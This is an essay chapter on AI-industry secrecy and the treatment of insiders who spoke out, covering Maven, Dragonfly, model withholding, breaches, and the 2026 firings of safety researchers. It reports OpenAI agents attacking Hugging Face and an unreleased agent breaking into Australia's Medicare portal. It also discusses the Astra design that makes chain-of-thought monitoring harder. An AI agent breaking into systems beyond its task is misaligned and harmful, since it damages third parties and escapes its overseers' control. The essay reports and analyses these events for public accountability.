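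## What AI companies have kept secret and how it came out

In 2018 Google employees exposed two company projects, one to analyse drone video for the Pentagon and the other to build a censored search engine for China. Like Buxtun, they objected to work that no clear rule forbade.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could pick out vehicles and other objects. Google joined as a subcontractor that September without announcing it. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI in Google's cloud business, advised colleagues by email to publicise the deal as ordinary cloud computing and "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI". Like the best cover stories for weapons programmes, this one would have been mostly true. (Li later said that it was against her principles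 to work on anything she thought would weaponise AI.)

Google's part in Maven stayed secret for about six months. It is unclear how many employees knew about the contract in autumn 2017. Some discussed it on an internal mailing list in late February 2018, and the news site Gizmodo reported it on 6 March. Google replied that its software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

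Staff then learned that the contract was larger than managers had told them. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, had said it was worth $9 million. In emails that reached reporters in May, the figure was at least $15 million, and the sales team hoped for as much as $250 million a year.

About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later the company published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

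Google is not known to have dismissed anyone for signing. Meredith Whittaker, who helped organise the protest and a later walkout over sexual harassment, said in 2019 that managers had told her to give up her outside work on AI ethics. Google denied retaliating, and she left that July. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

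### Dragonfly

Google closed its search engine in mainland China in 2010 because it no longer wanted to censor the results. In the spring of 2017 it secretly began building a new one for China, code-named Dragonfly, which would block websites and search terms that the Chinese government forbade. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about it. On 1 August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed the project, using internal documents and an anonymous source who had moral objections to it.

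Google kept the details even from staff responsible for checking for problems. Yonatan Zunger, an engineer who worked on the privacy review, later said that managers had shut privacy and security staff out of important meetings. Google responded that its privacy reviews were non-negotiable. After Dragonfly became public, an engineer whom managers had asked to work on it circulated a memo about how the prototype would track users, with a count of at least 215 people assigned to the project. Google told employees who had opened the memo to delete it.

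About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter asking for enough information to make ethical decisions about their work. Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned over Dragonfly and believed he was one of about five people to do so. In December 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress that the company had no plans to launch it. The following July another executive told a Senate committee that Google had ended the project.

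Dragonfly allows a rough comparison with Grimes's leak rates because there is an estimate of how many people knew. If 300 informed insiders kept it secret for 1.3 years, his method gives a leak rate of about 2,500 in a million per insider per year, around ten times his highest figure. One exposed case with a vague headcount cannot establish a rate for technology companies, but a higher rate would not be surprising, since Google's staff had less to fear from leaking than the NSA's.

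### From publishing to withholding

Until about 2019, the leading AI companies published most of their research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in an open paper in 2017. OpenAI announced at its founding in December 2015 that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Less than a month later, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote privately to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Elon Musk, one of the founders, replied that he agreed.

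OpenAI first withheld a language model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but released only a small version. The full model could write several paragraphs of plausible text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had built and released a copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The delay gave researchers some time to study the risks, but OpenAI had published enough of the method for others to repeat the work.

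In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that gave test scores but no details of the model's size, design, hardware, training data or training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

OpenAI also kept quiet about GPT-4's existence until seven months after the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI spent much of that time on safety testing, which is a good reason for a delay. But Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 for about five weeks when Microsoft confirmed it, so some people had used the model before they could know what it was.

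In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

### What secrecy protects

The strongest reason to withhold a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model, is the risk of misuse. A company can shut off an online service if criminals exploit it, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

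Theft is also a danger. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Companies also argue that they could not recover the enormous cost of training a model if rivals could copy it. Another argument is that publishing speeds up everyone's progress and leaves less time to make the models safe.

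These arguments are much weaker for information that would not help anyone build a model, steal one or make a weapon, such as the fact that a safety test failed or roughly how much copyrighted material a company used. The GPT-4 report cited both competition and safety without saying which one justified each omission. OpenAI promised to share more details with outside advisers who could weigh the two, but the public still has to trust the company that benefits from the secrecy.

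Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about the design of its technology. Executives told employees at a general meeting that April and also informed the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed that the hacker was a private individual and that no customer data had been stolen. The breach stayed out of the press until the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024, more than a year after the meeting.

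### What outsiders cannot see

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry: how companies acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release and what effects the models have afterwards. The report advised California, where many of the leading companies are based, to protect whistleblowers and outside testers and to require companies to publish more.

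By the summer of 2026, the most important information was often about models that AI companies were using internally but had not released. A regulator who tests only released products will miss these models. Outsiders learned of two of them because the models attacked computers belonging to others.

The first victim to speak up was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. It disclosed on 16 July that intruders had attacked its systems. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that it did not find out until 20 July, four days later, that its own agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) had probably done it. METR, a third-party evaluator, concluded in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack during a test of their hacking skills.

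### The Medicare breach

The Australian government did not notice that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its websites. An OpenAI research team had asked an unreleased model to look into medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, says the agent lacked the safeguards of public models. After failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the server behind Australia's Medicare statistics portal without a password.

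| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal, Services Australia |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
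| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it |
| Late September | The prime minister tells the public |

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had read patients' records or personal information. The model had read parts of internal program files and written a small test file to the server.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the figure that most coverage used, which counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In either time zone alone, the gap is 83 days. For about 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, so no insider could have leaked it. The company found the breach only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the attack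 on Hugging Face.

The remaining 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI knew by 12 August that it had broken into a government website, and anyone else who found the weakness could still have exploited it. The company eventually wrote to a public address for security tips. Staff checked it once a day, and Tom's Hardware reports that it attracted hoaxes. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. The framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, although OpenAI says it intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible.

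A good argument for a slow track is that publishing a weakness before the owner has fixed it helps other attackers. This justifies delay in telling the public, but it is a reason to tell the owner sooner.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him saying the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised immediate notification in future and a review of agents' tests going back to November 2025, and said OpenAI would support laws making reporting compulsory.

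The government was also in no hurry to publish. Its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. Services Australia's head of information security wrote that he would ask the company to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Once officials knew, the public relied on OpenAI and the government to disclose the breach, and both had reasons to control the timing.

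### Two leaks to the press

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery. Its sources linked the letter to a project called Q* ("Q-star"), which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and another outlet's source denied that the board had received one. Altman soon referred to an "unfortunate leak", which suggested that the project was real, but he did not explain what it was.

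Some people took the reports to mean that OpenAI was close to an AI that could match humans at almost everything. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. The leak correctly indicated that something important was happening in mathematical reasoning, but it revealed little more than the project's existence, and for ten months readers could not tell how much it mattered.

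A technique used in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of 2026, leaked shortly before the model's release. In early September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had changed the design in a way that would make the model reveal less of its thinking.

This worried people because it could make a model's reasoning harder to check. Models like o1 are transformers, which pass data through a stack of layers once for each word or piece of a word they write. To reason for longer, they write more text, called a chain of thought, which people or other software can read to check whether the model is planning something it should not do. With "recurrent depth", the model passes the data through some of its layers several times before it writes anything, so it can do more of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read directly. This saves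 computing power, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, and many business customers had been complaining about cost.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He and several colleagues said The Information had caused undue alarm, because OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning readable. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the design, and promised more details later.

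Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed out that reading the agents' chains of thought had been one of the few ways to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

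OpenAI's own account partly supports the critics. According to *Caution*, an opinion piece in Mint, the company acknowledged in a blog post that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" compared with the previous model. Pachocki's claim that the reasoning remains legible could still be true, because the reasoning could be less legible than before but legible enough. But outsiders can't check how much less legible it is or how much of the change comes from recurrent depth.

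The company could have answered both questions without publishing the design. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report how well people could monitor their models' reasoning. Such a report, published before the leak, would have given safety researchers most of what they needed without revealing the engineering. Instead they learned of the technique from a news article, and OpenAI began looking for the article's source. On 1 October the company dismissed three safety researchers, who deny breaking any rules, according to The Free Press Journal.

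### Accidents, courts and competitors

In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, exposed one of its own secrets by mistake. It had left thousands of unpublished files, including a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos, in website storage that anyone could search. Journalists at *Fortune* found the draft, in which Anthropic warned that the model posed serious cybersecurity risks. Anthropic blamed human error, confirmed that it was testing the model, and announced it about two weeks later. The public learned of the model only slightly early, but the draft showed how Anthropic described the danger before anyone outside the company had asked about it.

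Courts take longer, but they can make a company produce records that it would never have published. In 2023 a group of authors sued Meta for training its models on their books. Documents unsealed in January 2025 showed that employees had downloaded books from LibGen, a large library of pirated texts, and that some had felt uneasy about it. An internal memo indicated that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had approved the use of the material. Meta asked to keep much of this sealed, but the judge thought that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to protect information that competitors could use. (He later ruled for Meta on the main copyright question, so the documents exposed a practice that he did not find illegal on the arguments before him.)

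The emails about OpenAI's plans to become less open, private for eight years, also came out because of a lawsuit. Musk sued in February 2024, accusing the company of abandoning its founding mission, and OpenAI published the emails days later to show that he had agreed to the plans. More documents may come out through California's case against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the state accuses the company of failing to keep its models secure.

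A competitor can also make a secret worthless by working it out, as Stanford and MIT researchers did with GCHQ's cipher. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's full chain of thought and gave competitive advantage as one reason. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a reasoning model with similar scores on many tests, and published a detailed account of its training. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models, so the discovery may not have been fully independent. Still, the general method was public within months, while GCHQ's researchers had stayed ahead for years. Competitors can work out only methods this way, so they could not have learned from their own research that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website.

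### A recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recording device in a San Francisco conference room where executives met and briefed government officials. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. The Los Angeles Times article *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that that model of recorder was on sale at Amazon for $24.

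The FBI investigated after OpenAI referred the case to it, and on 9 October the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors say that his wife's chatbot account contained questions about how to capture audio and encrypt a memory card, and that a camera later filmed him checking behind the television. He and two relatives had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. His lawyer said the flight had been arranged earlier and the allegations were out of character. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data.

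Prosecutors charged Alfozan only with illegally intercepting conversations, though the case immediately looked like espionage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it showed why winning the race to superintelligence was a matter of national security. But in November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They did tell the court that one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes the judge who granted him bail: "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for more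 time.

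## How AI insiders who spoke out have been treated

AI companies can dismiss employees for talking but cannot send them to prison. Until May 2024, OpenAI could also threaten to cancel shares that employees had already earned. The table lists the best-known cases in the order they became public. The last column gives changes that followed a departure but were not necessarily caused by it.

| Person | Company | Told | Departure | Change afterwards |
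|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google | Managers, an internal mailing list | December 2020; dismissal or resignation disputed | New rules on reviewing papers and on departures |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | Colleagues, board members | Dismissed, April 2024 | None known |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Colleagues, then the press | Resigned, April 2024 | OpenAI gave up its hold over vested shares |
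| Suchir Balaji | OpenAI | The press | Resigned, August 2024 | None known |
| Ryan Beiermeister | OpenAI | Colleagues | Dismissed, January 2026 | OpenAI postponed the feature she opposed |
| Devin Kim | xAI | Managers | Dismissed, September 2025 | None known |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | The public | Resigned, September 2026 | Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators |
| Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang | OpenAI | Colleagues, a board member, outside researchers | Dismissed, October 2026 | None known |

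### Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues inside and outside the company wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. They warned about the energy it takes to train the models and the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet. In November Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the employees' names off it.

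Gebru replied that she would remove her name if Google told her who had objected and how they had decided. Otherwise, she wrote, she would agree on a date to leave. She also complained to an internal mailing list about the order and about how Google treated women and minority staff. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing her email to the list as a reason. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said she had submitted the paper too late for a proper review and had ignored recent work on reducing the problems it described.

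The two sides largely agree about what she wrote but disagree about whether an offer to leave on certain conditions counts as a resignation. Google's version is weak on one point, since she had proposed to discuss a departure date and the company ended her employment at once.

Thousands of Google employees and outside academics signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had used a program to search her emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential documents outside the company. The same month it promised to change how it reviewed papers and handled sensitive departures. The paper came out in March, and the dispute probably won it many more readers.

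### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. After a hacker stole details of the company's technology in 2023, he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its most important secrets. He showed the memo to colleagues and then to some board members. By his account, managers were unhappy that the board had seen it, and he received a formal warning.

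In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that nobody outside the company knew what the information was. In June Aschenbrenner said that in his case it was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He says he had checked it for anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared such documents. When he asked which part was confidential, he says, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

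Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI told him that the security memo was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal, and said it had told the board about the 2023 breach before he joined. Zvi cautions in the blog post *OpenAI #8* that the details come from Aschenbrenner. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employer may enforce a real rule most strictly against someone it already wants to fire.

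### Daniel Kokotajlo and the exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists him among eight recent departures of people known for their concerns about safety. Another was Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

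OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, meaning it became fully theirs, over several years. Employees normally keep vested equity after they leave. But OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them for life from disparaging the company and forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who did not sign within 60 days could lose their vested equity. The company could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales where they could exchange equity for cash. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned.

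The clause that hid the agreement made it a deep secret in Pozen's sense, because outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed. Vox reported on it on 17 May 2024. The next day Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, one of them signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released nearly all of them from the promise not to criticise it, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

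This case produced the clearest change of any described here. Journalists could print the wording of the agreement, which they cannot do with an employer's motive for a dismissal. The threat also affected every employee's savings, whatever they thought about safety. Because Kokotajlo had resigned, OpenAI could not answer him by pointing to misconduct.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 with the unreleased GPT-4, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this but later admitted it. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited the episode in a letter to Altman as evidence that OpenAI put profits before safety. A non-disparagement agreement might well have prevented Kokotajlo from telling anyone.

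In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's other contracts also discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. Their lawyer was Stephen Kohn, who had represented Frederic Whitehurst. Senators asked OpenAI for proof that it had changed its practices, but Whistleblower Network News reports that Kohn told the *Washington Post* their requests were "not sufficient". Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying departments had more and more say over what they could publish.

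### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to VentureBeat, 11 of the signatories were current or former OpenAI researchers and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. They argued, in a passage that Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes, that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and asked them to accept four principles:

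- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding vested pay.
- They would set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let staff discuss risks in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other procedures had failed.

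The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide that the other procedures have failed. The signatories tried to limit this by saying that staff should use an adequate anonymous procedure first, once one existed. Canada's secrecy law puts a similar condition on officials who claim to have leaked in the public interest, but there a judge decides whether the condition was met, and the letter did not provide for a judge.

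OpenAI answered that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. In October 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. By then the dispute over Kokotajlo's equity, which began before the letter, had led it to largely meet the first request. No leading company is known to have accepted the fourth request.

### Suchir Balaji

Suchir Balaji worked at OpenAI for nearly four years and helped collect training data for its models. He came to believe that training on copyrighted work without permission broke American law and damaged the livelihoods of the people who produced it. He left in August 2024 and explained his reasons to the *New York Times* that October. OpenAI replied that it used publicly available data in a way the law allows. It did not deny training on copyrighted work without permission, so the dispute was over whether doing so was legal.

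Balaji died in San Francisco that November, aged 26. The city's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide. The police found insufficient evidence of homicide and closed the case.

### Ryan Beiermeister and Devin Kim

Ryan Beiermeister led the OpenAI team that wrote the rules for using its products. She told colleagues she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow erotic conversations, because she feared it would harm some users and the company could not reliably keep teenagers out. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that the company had accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, and it later postponed the feature.

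The timing does not show that she lost her job for her views. Nobody outside the company has seen the evidence for the discrimination complaint, so outsiders cannot judge the complaint either.

Devin Kim joined Elon Musk's company xAI in 2024 as one of its early employees and soon held a senior position. In a suit filed in a California court on 9 June 2026, he claims that he repeatedly warned managers that the company was neglecting safety, particularly in its chatbot Grok, and would break the law. He says that Musk wanted proper safety tests but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, ignored those instructions. Kim says that Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on safety (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026).

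These are one side's claims, and neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, immediately responded to a request for comment. Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, so he has not been shut out of the field. To sue, he had to set out his accusations in detail, and if the case continues the companies will have to explain why they dismissed him. None of the other dismissed employees discussed here is known to have sued.

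### Warnings before and after the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned of this kind of accident. They emailed senior executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that executives told them the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

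The two employees are not known to have suffered for their emails. They did what employers usually ask staff with concerns to do, but it made no difference.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in public days after METR published its late-August report on how OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. He called reading the report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". He warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity, but he was not trying to reveal a secret. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. He later repeated the warning in testimony, shown in a video that accompanies CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

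On 12 September, soon after Coxon left, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its pace and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The resignation may have hurried both men, but there are other possible causes. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for a slowdown, and the attack on Hugging Face had already frightened politicians.

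### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at the company. All three had worked on the 2025 paper about monitoring models' reasoning, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, co-wrote. Balesni and Korbak led that work before they joined OpenAI. The fullest account of the dismissals is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

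Balesni and Korbak both had work-related reasons to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, an independent AI safety organisation. In the summer of 2026 Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

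Korbak dealt with Greenblatt through the Hugging Face investigation. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which had hired Greenblatt to help interpret the agents' logs. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. He wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's own messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app.

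On 1 September The Information published its article about Astra's design, which makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Within weeks OpenAI began an inquiry into the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to delete automatically.

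About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. METR has since hired him.

### What the two sides say

By their own accounts, the three researchers were not all given the same reason for their firing. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He and Korbak also say managers cited the disappearing messages.

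Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. According to her post in Financial Express, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says the executive's messages appeared among her own on her phone, and that she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had no problem with the access itself, but did not explain what the problem was.

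On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied being the source of The Information's article, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports, and said they had followed the company's rules as they stood at the time. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, to keep its models' reasoning readable and to let its researchers talk openly to others in the field. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying on social media that they lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI".

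OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and agreed with the three about readable reasoning. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI also told NPR that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" later that month.

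Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI has not said which information the three mishandled, who received it or which written rule they broke. It has not publicly shown that any of them was the source of The Information's article. The researchers say they never received a written explanation. But they have not published the authorisation that Balesni says he had, or the messages to Greenblatt, some of which no longer exist.

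The disappearing messages are hard to interpret. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and someone who handles sensitive material has good reason not to leave it on a phone. But a company investigating a leak also has good reason to worry about conversations it cannot check, and the deleted messages could have incriminated the researchers or cleared them. American regulators have fined banks heavily for letting staff do business on such apps, because the messages leave no record. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not its only reason for the dismissals.

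On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI for many of the missing details. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes their letter, which contained 11 sets of questions due by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. Wang had claimed that she and her colleagues were not the first, and the members asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. They also noted that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter, dated 31 August, had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives before the Hugging Face attack.

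### Why a pretext is hard to prove

A pretext is a stated reason for a dismissal that hides the real one. People who suspect one usually look at the timing, whether the employer's explanation has changed, and how the employer treated others who broke the same rule. These checks don't help much with the October dismissals.

The dismissals came soon after the researchers had argued for readable reasoning and more access for METR, but also soon after the leak, so the timing fits both explanations. OpenAI's public account is broader than the reasons the three say they heard in person. The company may have looked for better reasons afterwards, or it may not have wanted to give details in a short and unpleasant meeting. It would help to know how many other employees used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, but only OpenAI can find out.

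The researchers' work makes the question even harder. Most employees have no reason to discuss internal matters with outsiders, so a rule against it seldom interferes with their jobs, but Korbak could not have done his job without such discussions. Anyone who talks to an evaluator every day will sooner or later say something that a strict reader of the rules could object to, and a manager who wanted to get rid of him could wait for that to happen. The job would also be excellent cover for someone who did want to leak. The same message could be part of an authorised investigation, a breach of confidentiality or both.

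Two years earlier, Aschenbrenner had also sent a document to outside researchers for comment, and he and OpenAI likewise disagreed about whether it was confidential. Clear rules would have helped in both cases, such as a written list of forbidden subjects, a recorded channel for talking to evaluators and a named person who could approve exceptions. Korbak has asked for such rules. They would also protect the company, because it could point to the rule that someone had broken.

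One fairly good argument in the company's favor is that more than a thousand people signed the July letter calling for a slowdown, so signing it can hardly have been enough to get someone fired. But most of those people did not spend the summer helping outsiders investigate their employer. In Whitehurst's case, an inspector general could read the FBI's files and question everyone involved, and even he could not settle every question about motive. Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have had comparable access to its inquiry.

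The dismissals may discourage other employees whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand, but the fear would be reasonable, because an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid doing it. Nolan argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that for now AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch, in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), sees the dismissals as a warning against leaving the companies to supervise themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral, but his conclusion requires only that outsiders can't check OpenAI's account, not that OpenAI lied.

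### Evaluators as an authorised channel

If an independent evaluator worked inside an AI company, employees could raise concerns with it without leaking anything. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators this kind of access in September 2026, but the two companies have given METR very different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
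| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Misbehaviour in one large training run, in the first phase |
| Access | Six people with company computers, office space and internal systems | Versions of the model saved during training, test results and monitoring records |
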